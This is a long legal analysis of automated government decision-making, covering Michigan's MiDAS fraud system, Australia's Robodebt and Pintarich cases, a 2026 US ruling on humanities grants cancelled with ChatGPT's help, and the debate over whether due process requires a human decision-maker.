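The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made no such claim for much of its fraud detection. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that compared workers' claims with employers' records and flagged discrepancies. The system often spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, so someone who had worked for only part of a quarter appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits. Similar averaging also caused many of the false debts in Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme.

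MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, about whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not answer within about ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud against them. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

A 2017 state review found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made on its own by August 2015 were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%, the figure most accounts quote. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 findings, but 44% of those were wrong, so their involvement did not make the process reliable. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap in error rates does not measure exactly what the staff contributed.

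The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015. Two main lawsuits sought money for the people it had already accused. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had taken their property without due process under the Michigan constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that they could claim damages from the state. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, to be shared among about 3,000 people. The settlement covered people whose money the agency had seized, a much smaller group than those it had accused.

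The other lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, named agency officials and three companies. FAST Enterprises had built the system, CSG Government Solutions had helped manage the project, and SAS had supplied fraud detection software. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit refused to give the officials immunity from the due process claim at that early stage. The court reasoned that the law had long clearly required the state to give people notice and a chance to respond before taking their benefits, and that using a computer did not make this rule uncertain.

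The companies argued that the Constitution binds governments, not private firms. In 2018 the trial court let claims against them proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the firms worked closely enough with the agency to count as state actors. The ruling did not establish that the firms were liable, and the state paid the $20 million. In the Idaho, Arkansas, Houston and Wisconsin cases, the plaintiffs did not sue the vendors. Due process litigation has mostly left agencies responsible for the software they bought, which gives agencies much more reason than vendors to check it.

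### Recent rulings on benefits and visas

More recent rulings have been much the same. In August 2024 a federal judge, Waverly Crenshaw, held that Tennessee had violated the Medicaid statute, due process and disability law in a case about its system for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid. The system had failed to load some data, put people in the wrong households and ended coverage for people who still qualified. Judge Crenshaw objected to the wrong results and the poor opportunities to correct them.

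In spring 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database. The search returned roughly 6,400 matches, and ICE ended thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. Many of the students had only a dismissed charge or a minor offense. In *Doe v. Trump*, Judge Jeffrey White held in May 2025 that the terminations were probably unlawful because the agency had acted arbitrarily and ignored its own regulations. He temporarily barred ICE nationwide from arresting or detaining students because of the terminations.

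Ordinary administrative law was enough to stop ICE, without a special rule for machines. Matching names against a database, as ICE did, is hardly artificial intelligence, but the same legal reasoning would apply to a more advanced tool. A 2026 ruling on humanities grants that officials had terminated with the help of ChatGPT raised further questions about who had made the decision.

The students could sue because ICE had changed their records. It would have been much harder to challenge the search itself. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners objected that the Food and Drug Administration would not act against the use of unapproved drugs for executions, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Engstrom explains that later cases extended this presumption to decisions to investigate, and that people under investigation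 usually have to wait for a final decision before they can sue. He concludes that almost any challenge to a tool for choosing enforcement targets would fail. If MiDAS had only suggested names to investigators, the people it flagged might have had no case until an investigator accused them.

### Whether due process requires a human

These courts required notice that explains the decision, a real opportunity to contest it, a method that is not arbitrary and, in Arkansas, proper rulemaking. None held that the Constitution generally requires a human to make the decision. An agency could meet all of these requirements with software alone, at least until someone appeals.

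The absence of such a holding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because courts answer the arguments that parties make, and a claimant who can win by showing that a notice was unintelligible has no reason to argue for a new constitutional right. Nearly all of these claimants could also eventually take their cases to a human hearing officer, so courts have rarely had to consider a system with no human at any stage. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman cite a 2011 Massachusetts trial court ruling that distinguished computer-assisted decisions from an autonomous decision that a court had rejected in an earlier case. A ruling by a single state trial court carries little weight elsewhere, but it suggests that judges may see a difference between the two kinds of decision.

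Coglianese and Lai argue that a human is not necessary. They reason that software should easily pass the due process balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) if it makes fewer mistakes and costs less. Due process might one day even require such software. The argument is sound under the balancing test, but it depends on somebody knowing the error rate. Michigan's agency learned its software's error rate only after accusing tens of thousands of people. The test also does not settle a *Morgan* claim, in which the claimant objects that the official who had to hear the evidence never considered it.

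Under OMB's April 2025 memorandum, people affected by high-impact AI should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman point out that the current memoranda dropped an earlier instruction to tell affected people that an agency had used AI. People who do not know that AI was used are unlikely to ask for human review.

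Danielle Citron, a law professor, anticipated much of this litigation in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that automated systems break down the usual separation between making a general rule and applying it to one person. Programmers who translate a policy into code can change it without anyone noticing. In Colorado, they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron's answer was to adapt the existing duties to the technology:

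- Systems should keep an audit trail showing which rules and facts produced each decision, so that a notice can give real reasons.
- Hearing officers should learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and should explain in detail any reliance on one.
- Agencies should test their software and let outsiders examine it.
- They should not automate a policy that ought to have gone through public rulemaking and did not.

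Most of the later rulings fit Citron's proposal. An audit trail would have helped in Idaho, and Arkansas lost because it automated a policy without proper rulemaking. Citron favored automation for fixed rules but, even with better procedures, wanted people to keep decisions that depend on judgment about individual circumstances. To that extent, her proposal reserves some work for humans based on the type of decision.

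Engstrom also favors adapting existing law, but warns against asking much more of software than of people. When the Social Security Administration introduced its grid, it defended some of the details by citing its staff's long experience rather than full statistical proof. If courts demanded elaborate testing from algorithms alone, agencies might keep using staff whose judgments nobody tests. That would be a real loss where the software would have been better, but it would have been a small one in Michigan, where even basic testing could have exposed the problem.

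In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the usual arguments support a general right to have a human decide. People also make errors and hold biases, and they often cannot accurately explain their decisions. Letting a person override a good model can make its results worse. Huq points out that many human decisions already involve very little hearing, though claimants may value being heard by a person. He suggests instead a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which would focus the law on how well the system works.

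Huq's proposal would have helped the people MiDAS accused more than a right to a human would have, because staff were involved in so many of the wrong findings. It would have helped Houston's teachers less unless they also had access to the model, because nobody outside SAS could tell how well calibrated it was. It would not have helped the stockyard agencies. The statute had promised them a hearing before the official who set the rates, so they did not have to prove that a Secretary who read the evidence would have set better ones.

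## The humanities grants case of 2026

In early April 2025, the federal government notified more than 1,400 scholars, writers and institutions that it had canceled their grants. The grants, worth more than $100 million, came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which supports work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Two men from outside the agency had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel.

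Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and on May 7, 2026 they won *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* in the federal trial court in Manhattan. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, held the cancellations unlawful on three separate grounds. One line of argument depended on which official had made the decision, a question judges rarely had to ask in the earlier cases on benefits and staff appraisal.

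### The process Congress laid down

The NEH statute gives the agency's Chair, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, the power to award grants. Before approving or rejecting an application, the Chair must normally wait for a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities, whose other 26 members are private citizens with a record in the field. The Council may delegate its role to the Chair for applications of $30,000 or less, but it must still review the Chair's actions. In practice, panels of expert reviewers and NEH staff assess each proposal before it reaches the Council. The Council's advice is not binding, but Chairs have followed it more than 90% of the time.

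The rules for ending a grant are less strict about procedure, since the Chair need not always consult the Council, but they allow few reasons. If a recipient substantially fails to carry out the purpose of the award, the Chair may hold that against future applications, forbid the use of NEH's name or require a disclaimer. A general regulation on federal grants also lets an agency end an award if the recipient breaks its terms or, "to the extent authorized by law", if the award no longer serves the agency's priorities. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with roughly two decades at NEH, could remember only a couple of terminations, and the ones he described involved grantees who had not complied with their terms.

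### The screening

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". In February he ordered agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

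On March 12, two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants".

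Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", taken from the agency's spreadsheet, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and included an explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He copied the explanations word for word into later spreadsheets as "DEI rationales", and the final lists drew on those spreadsheets.

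| | Awarding a grant | Canceling the grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material reviewed | The application | A short description in a spreadsheet |
| Reviewers | Expert panels, NEH staff and the Council | NEH staff, then two DOGE staff using keywords and ChatGPT |
| Question | Is this good work in the humanities? | Does it relate to DEI or otherwise conflict with the new administration's priorities? |
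| Last word | The Chair | DOGE, as the court found |

The comparison is a little unfair to DOGE, because Congress wrote the process on the left for awarding grants. But nothing in the statute provides for the process on the right.

One of the court's examples was a grant for a history called "How the City Became Plastic", about the plastics industry's campaign to change city building codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes. Its explanation summarized the campaign and added the tag "#DEI", without connecting the two.

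The other example is a pair of projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognize their contributions and experiences. It answered no for a West Texas program in which veterans and others would discuss war literature, because the program "focuses on veterans".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what answer Fox wanted and supplied it. That is possible, but she cited no test of it, and the answer about West Texas is slight evidence against it. The question itself explains much of the result, because most projects about history or culture relate to diversity somehow if the standard is "at all".

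DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them archival projects such as editions of George Washington's and Thomas Jefferson's papers.

### Who made the decision

The notices carried the name of Michael McDonald, NEH's Acting Chair. The government argued that his signature settled the matter, and that the official Congress had chosen had therefore made the decision.

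The emails were evidence against it. On March 31 Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was getting "pressure from the top" and asked whether he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. The next day McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request.

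DOGE also handled the paperwork. Fox sent the notices from an address outside NEH's official channels. McDonald allowed DOGE to use his name but did not type the signature, and he assumed that DOGE staff had. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the rationales, and he testified that he did not think AI was suitable for the job. He disagreed with the rationales he was shown at his deposition. An NEH director told grantees that "this was not an agency decision".

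McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". A judge normally may not rule without a trial if witnesses genuinely disagree about an important fact. McMahon held that this testimony did not create a genuine dispute because the documents and McDonald's other answers heavily contradicted it. For example, McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and canceled similar ones. An appeals court might be less willing to disregard sworn testimony, but it would have to account for the April 1 email.

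The grantees needed a great deal of evidence to reach this point. One version of the notice cited the President's agenda and mentioned neither DEI nor AI. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which described how anyone had selected the grants. After the judge ordered a better response, the government produced about 3,700 more, and the plaintiffs questioned the officials under oath, which the 1941 *Morgan* ruling usually prevents. Earlier, in 2025, the same judge had found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to win on the question of authority.

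### Authority: whose was missing

The plaintiffs' first successful claim was that the cancellations were ultra vires. They brought it without relying on a statute that authorizes such suits. Courts allow this only when no statute rules out review, the plaintiffs have no other adequate way to obtain it, and the officials plainly exceeded their powers.

McMahon found that DOGE had no authority at all over NEH grants. Congress had given the funding power to the Chair, not to DOGE. An executive order could not give DOGE that power, because a President can direct how officials use the powers Congress has granted but cannot create new ones. In any case, the orders on DOGE left decisions with agency heads and assigned its staff to advise them. In a separate case, the government had told the Supreme Court that no statute had created DOGE and that its role was purely advisory.

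DOGE, and in particular its staff members Fox and Cavanaugh, therefore lacked the authority to select the grants. McDonald did have authority, since the statute named his office. The judge did not ask whether ChatGPT could hold a power, and this part of the opinion mentions ChatGPT only in describing how DOGE took control of the selection. She called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf" because it hid the role of two unauthorized people, and it would still have been one if they had picked the grants without ChatGPT.

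Some of her reasoning extends beyond DOGE, since she wrote that the statute does not let anyone cancel awarded grants en masse on ideological grounds. But her formal declaration on authority concerns only DOGE officials, and she did not decide what an agency head may do "in appropriate circumstances". The declaration is also oddly broad, given that her objection throughout was that DOGE had stopped advising and started deciding. It covers power to "identify, select, or direct" terminations, and an adviser might properly identify candidates for termination.

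In *Consumers' Research*, an agency's legal power to refuse was enough, however freely it gave its approval. McDonald also had that power on paper, but when he tried to use it, DOGE overrode him. McMahon's ruling helps less in the harder case of an official who signs everything without complaint. Nobody overrode the district officer who signed 70 benefit refusals in four hours, so the worker with the damaged spine could not simply rely on McMahon's reasoning.

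### Free speech

The free speech claim did not depend on who had made the decision. The government may choose its message when it speaks for itself, but it may not favor one viewpoint when it funds other people's speech. McMahon treated NEH grants as funding for other people's speech because Congress had created the program to support independent scholarship, the public would attribute a funded book to its author, and NEH did not control what grantees wrote.

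The government accepted that it had ended grants because of their perceived connection to DEI, but argued that it has no duty to subsidize every form of expression. The judge agreed with the principle, but in the cases the government cited, Congress itself had restricted the funding. Here, by contrast, Congress had directed NEH to support work reflecting American diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. She found that DOGE had canceled 1,057 grants solely because of the DEI label. She found a second violation because DOGE had singled out grants for their association with the Biden administration.

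Canceling the plastics history because of a mistaken belief about its viewpoint was as unlawful as canceling a project that did promote DEI. A more accurate model would have led to fewer absurd cancellations, but the remaining ones would still have violated the First Amendment.

### Equal protection

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from treating people differently because of race unless it has a compelling reason and a closely tailored method. Similar limits, some less strict, apply to religion, national origin, sex and, in the New York federal courts, sexual orientation. McMahon found that DOGE had used all of these traits as grounds for cancelling grants, first through Fox's keywords and then through ChatGPT. In hundreds of cases the only rationale was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

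Fox testified that he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, and Fox defended that answer because the film was "focused on a singular race". The government said it wanted to reward merit and cut waste. The judge replied that race measures neither, and that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient constitutional test. The two veterans' projects illustrate her point, since the clearest difference between them was the veterans' ancestry.

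This holding seems more vulnerable on appeal than the others. The labels described each project's subject, not the race or sex of the grant holder. A white historian writing about Black soldiers would have lost the money too. The opinion moves quickly from one kind of classification to the other, and a higher court might want a fuller explanation.

### Why ChatGPT's labels were the government's own

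In response to the constitutional claims, the government suggested that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon firmly rejected this, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify a case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. She compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations and blames the software.

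She drew a general rule from this, that when the government adopts AI classifications as part of its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". An agency cannot easily avoid this rule, because officials adopt the output even if they accept it unread, and if they examine it and agree, the judgment is plainly theirs. The rule would be harder to apply to a program that acts without any official looking at the result, though an agency that installs such a program has arguably adopted its outputs in advance.

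The rule refers to "the Government," however, without identifying who within it must decide. ChatGPT's labels were the government's own because DOGE adopted them, but DOGE was the wrong part of the government to make the decision. An agency that accepts responsibility for its software may still have to show that the right official used it.

The rule also weakens the argument that limits on delegation reserve decisions for humans. If ChatGPT was an instrument, DOGE delegated no power to it, just as it delegated none to the spreadsheet. A court that follows McMahon will hold officials responsible for what their software produces, but it will have less reason to ask whether the law lets them delegate power to a machine.

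### If the Chair had run the prompt

Changing one fact at a time separates the role of AI from the rest.

| Who chose the grants, and how | Ruling on DOGE's authority | Free speech and equal protection |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE, with ChatGPT and the DEI question | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| DOGE, by reading every application for signs of DEI | Unlawful | Unlawful on the same reasoning |
| The Chair, with ChatGPT and the DEI question | Does not apply | Unlawful on the same reasoning |
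| The Chair, with ChatGPT and a question about missing financial reports | Does not apply | No obvious violation |

If McDonald had typed the question himself and sincerely accepted the answers, the first holding would have had no basis. The plaintiffs could still have argued that the statute did not let him cancel grants on this scale and for these reasons. But that argument would look more like an ordinary dispute about what a statute allows, and the Supreme Court warned in 2025 against presenting such disputes as ultra vires claims.

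Other law might have stopped a Chair from ending the grants, with or without ChatGPT. In a separate case in Massachusetts, a federal judge ruled that a grant termination clause does not let agencies cancel awards because they don't match the agencies' new priorities (Law360, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*). She later refused to suspend that ruling while the government appealed (Law360, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*). On her view, a Chair could not have ended the grants just because the President's priorities had changed.

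The last row of the table is the closest to the question of whether AI may be used. Suppose the Chair cancels every grant that ChatGPT flags for a missing report and never opens a file. The plaintiffs' claim that it was arbitrary to end grants en masse without considering each one would fit this case, but McMahon did not decide it. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether trial courts may hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won all the relief the claim could have given them. In describing what the injunction still allows, she wrote that NEH remains free to act on "lawful and individualized grounds". A future plaintiff may quote the word "individualized", but she did not say that a person must do the individual review.

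### Weight as a precedent

The court ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from canceling the same grants again on similar grounds. It did not order immediate payment, and grantees who want to enforce a right to the money may have to sue in another court.

MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an encyclopedia entry from June 30, 2026, reports that NEH has begun restoring the grants. The entry mentions no appeal or stay, although the government's usual sixty days to appeal had not quite run out by then. It also suggests that the ruling's passage on blaming ChatGPT could become a precedent in other AI cases. A trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, but they will probably find this point persuasive, because the opposite rule would let an agency avoid constitutional limits by using software.

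The free speech holding is less secure. In 2025, a federal appeals court in California took a similar view of DEI grant cuts at an early stage of another case. But judges on the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, have questioned whether cuts to a nonprofit's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*. If higher courts came to share those doubts, the ruling on DOGE's authority could still undo the 2025 cancellations, but a Chair could try to cancel the grants again in the proper form, using the same prompt.

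## Australia: whether a computer's output is a decision

In the humanities grants case, the government had to answer for ChatGPT's labels because officials had adopted them. By contrast, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia let an agency disown a computer-generated letter. The judges held, two to one, that the letter was not a decision, because no official had reached the conclusion it contained.

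### A letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a bill for about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation may do this on several grounds, including special circumstances that make a waiver fair and reasonable. The Commissioner had delegated this power to a Deputy Commissioner, who had authorized an officer, Ian Celantano, to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

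The two men spoke by telephone in early December and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Celantano wrote in his notes that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a letter template, one of hundreds in the system. This produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, 2015. The letter called this amount a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and he could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there.

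The bank lent Pintarich the money relying on the letter, and he paid on the due date. The office then treated most of the interest as still owing. In May 2015 it demanded another A$344,604.90. A year later it waived part of the interest, partly because it had wrongly told him in the letter that the lump sum would clear the debt.

Pintarich challenged this last decision as ultra vires. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again to withdraw part of the waiver.

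### The majority's test

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the natural reading of the letter was that the office had agreed to take the lump sum to settle his bill in full. But they held, drawing on a 1999 refugee case, that a decision generally has two elements: an official reaches a conclusion through a mental process, and an outward act then makes that conclusion final.

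The letter was an outward act, but it did not reflect a conclusion Celantano had reached. He had not considered the application against the statutory grounds for waiving interest. He also thought he lacked the authority to waive so much, because an internal policy capped officers at his level at A$75,000, though the policy did not limit his legal authority. He had decided only to give Pintarich until the end of January to pay, which the majority treated as a separate matter.

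The two judges conceded that the result might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable. They expected such cases to be rare, and noted that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not match what the official had concluded. They accepted that their test might not suit every legal issue. Pintarich then tried and failed to take the case to Australia's highest court, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

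### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have applied an objective test, under which a court asks whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was handling Pintarich's request and meant to send a letter about it. Kerr saw no difference between this and a case in which Celantano dictated the right letter, got the wrong one back from the typist and signed it without checking.

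Kerr also thought technology was making the majority's test outdated. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already made decisions in bulk by computer and involved people only when somebody asked for a review. For the same reason, he doubted that cases like this one would stay rare.

His approach would not make every clerical error permanent, because Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a decision with a serious legal defect as void and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue that the decision was void on this ground. If he had, the court would have had to find a legal error serious enough to undo the letter. That seems fairer than asking what Celantano had in mind, because Pintarich would have had a better chance of contesting the claimed error.

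### Whose state of mind, and who can prove it

The majority's test appeals to people who want officials to make the decisions. If a decision requires an official to reach a conclusion, software cannot make one by itself, and a claimant refused by a program could argue that the agency still owes them a decision. The worker with the damaged spine could use this argument if the software had sent the refusal on its own. It would be weaker against the officer who signed the refusals in bulk, because that officer did conclude that the claims should fail, however little thought went into it.

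But Pintarich had received a favorable outcome, and he lost it under this test. An agency also controls most of the evidence about what its officials were thinking. The tax office defeated Pintarich, who had trusted its letter, by using its own officer's account of his reasoning. Neither a taxpayer nor a bank can tell from such a letter whether anybody meant it, and Kerr pointed out that the bank in this case might have made a loan it would otherwise have refused.

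Pintarich might have done better arguing contract law or estoppel, which can hold people to what they have led others to rely on. He raised these arguments only on appeal, after the judges had asked about them, and all three judges agreed that it was too late. According to the journal article *‘It is a bad look’*, a senior tax officer thought the refusal to waive the interest was "a bad look".

The test could also make automated outcomes harder to challenge. Under one of the main statutes on judicial review of federal action, people mostly seek review of "decisions", so an agency might argue that a program's output is not a decision. The majority did not go that far. It said that earlier cases on which decisions are reviewable gave limited help with the question before it.

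### Deeming provisions

Parliament can avoid the problem with a deeming provision, a statutory clause that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Australia had several before *Pintarich*. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, to use computer programs under the Secretary's control for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision produced by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

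Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 gives the immigration minister a similar power. It covers making decisions, exercising powers and complying with obligations, but only under designated parts of migration law, mostly concerning visas. Kerr cited a third example, from the statute on registering business names.

Under these clauses, no person needs to have considered the case, so the first half of the majority's test no longer matters. The clauses also bind the agency, which cannot easily deny that an output is a decision when the statute treats it as the Secretary's. Such a clause might not have helped Pintarich, however. It would have applied only if the tax office had arranged for a program to decide on waivers, and the template system just wrote letters.

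A deeming provision determines whose decision it is, but not whether the decision is lawful. If the Secretary could not lawfully have refused a claim on the available evidence, the program cannot either. Section 6A also does not distinguish calculation from judgment. A program can calculate a rate of payment from a formula, but it is less clear how a program could be "satisfied" that someone had a reasonable excuse.

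Section 495B of the Migration Act also lets the minister replace a computer's decision if the program was not working correctly, but only with a decision more favorable to the applicant. A similar rule for tax letters would have stopped the tax office from using its computer's mistake against Pintarich.

Lawyers who draft new automation clauses now have to consider discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments that want automation written into a bill, singles out questions such as whether a person is "fit and proper" or whether something is in the public interest. Senate committees will ask whether a proposed system would make discretionary decisions of this kind, and whether it might "fetter" a discretion. The rule against fettering requires an official who has a choice to consider each case on its merits rather than apply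 a policy mechanically. Parliament can still pass a clause that raises these concerns.

### Robodebt

Section 6A was already in force when the government began the welfare scheme known as Robodebt in 2015. Unemployment and student benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The welfare agency took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the earnings they had reported.

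Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spread the earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. The student therefore appeared to have failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the agency calculated a debt.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not reply or could not find the records, the system used the average. The agency had started about 20,000 investigations a year under the old method, compared with about 20,000 a week at Robodebt's peak.

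Deanna Amato challenged one of these debts in the Federal Court after the government took her tax refund to pay it. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the court declared by consent that the demand was not valid because the averaged tax data could not support a conclusion that she owed the money. Because of this concession, no judge had to rule on the scheme after full argument.

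A class action followed. The government had used averaging to claim about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. Under a court-approved settlement in 2021, it paid A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding the money and dropping the remaining debts. After a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) showed how much officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

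The commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Officials went ahead without resolving the problem. Later, they avoided getting legal advice that might have stopped them, or left it unfinished.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Robodebt as automated decision-making that caused harm at scale without adequate legal control. That is accurate, but the scheme failed in two ways that call for different remedies. The legal failure was using an average as proof of a debt. A clerk doing the same calculation by hand would also have broken the law, and staff had sometimes used averages before 2015. Section 6A could not fix this, because the Secretary had no power to find a debt on that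 evidence, with or without a computer.

Delegation failed here because the scheme removed the officers who used to look for better evidence. Nobody on the government's side had to check whether a particular person had worked in a particular fortnight, so the recipient had to disprove the debt. This explains why there were so many errors. But putting officers back would not have been enough, because officers instructed to accept the average would have approved the same debts, though more slowly. Later versions of the scheme gave staff a larger role and still relied on averages.

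### Reform by 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, explanations in plain language and public access to the rules and algorithms. It also wanted a body to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The government agreed in 2023 to consider such a framework, according to Brookes's *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, summarized in the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

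In September 2026, without waiting for the government's version, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on automated decisions in government. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as the country's first mandatory framework for such decisions. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. Germany already has a statutory rule against fully automating decisions that involve discretion. Under Chaney's bill, agencies would also have to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. The bill would not itself authorize automation, so agencies would still need a deeming provision or similar authority.

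On its own, the bill's rule on discretion would have stopped little of Robodebt, because calculating a debt is not supposed to involve discretion. The bill's ban on unlawful automation applies more directly, but it would still depend on someone being willing to call the scheme unlawful.

A more modest change takes effect on December 10, 2026, when bodies covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose their use of automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to Corrs' *Automated decision-making*. People can learn from a general policy that an agency uses a program, but not why the program refused them.

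### The aged-care tool

The most active dispute concerns a system in which a person formally makes the decision but cannot change the result. Since November 2025, assessors have used the Integrated Assessment Tool to evaluate older Australians who want publicly funded help at home. They enter each applicant's answers about their health and circumstances, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support. HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department insists this is a rule-based process and not AI.

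In emails released in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), staff explained that officials called assessment delegates decide each person's classification under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, but must use the methods that the rules prescribe. The doctrine against fettering gives an applicant little help because it protects discretion that a statute has granted, and these delegates have none over the result.

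Guidance for assessors in May 2025 still allowed them to adjust the tool's results. But officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to stop assessors overriding the tool dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was if they could not overrule the algorithm and it did not count their qualitative observations.

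The department responds that funding is limited and a standard method distributes it consistently. American officials defended the disability grid in much the same way, but claimants could argue that the grid did not fit their case. Australia does not expect to open a review route for exceptional circumstances until January 2027.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found on October 26, 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. It had published information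 about the algorithm earlier that month, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were right or count how often they were wrong. The case for an override therefore rests on assessors' ability to recognize a bad result, not on a known error rate. Recorded overrides would provide some of the missing evidence by showing where trained people disagreed with the tool and why.

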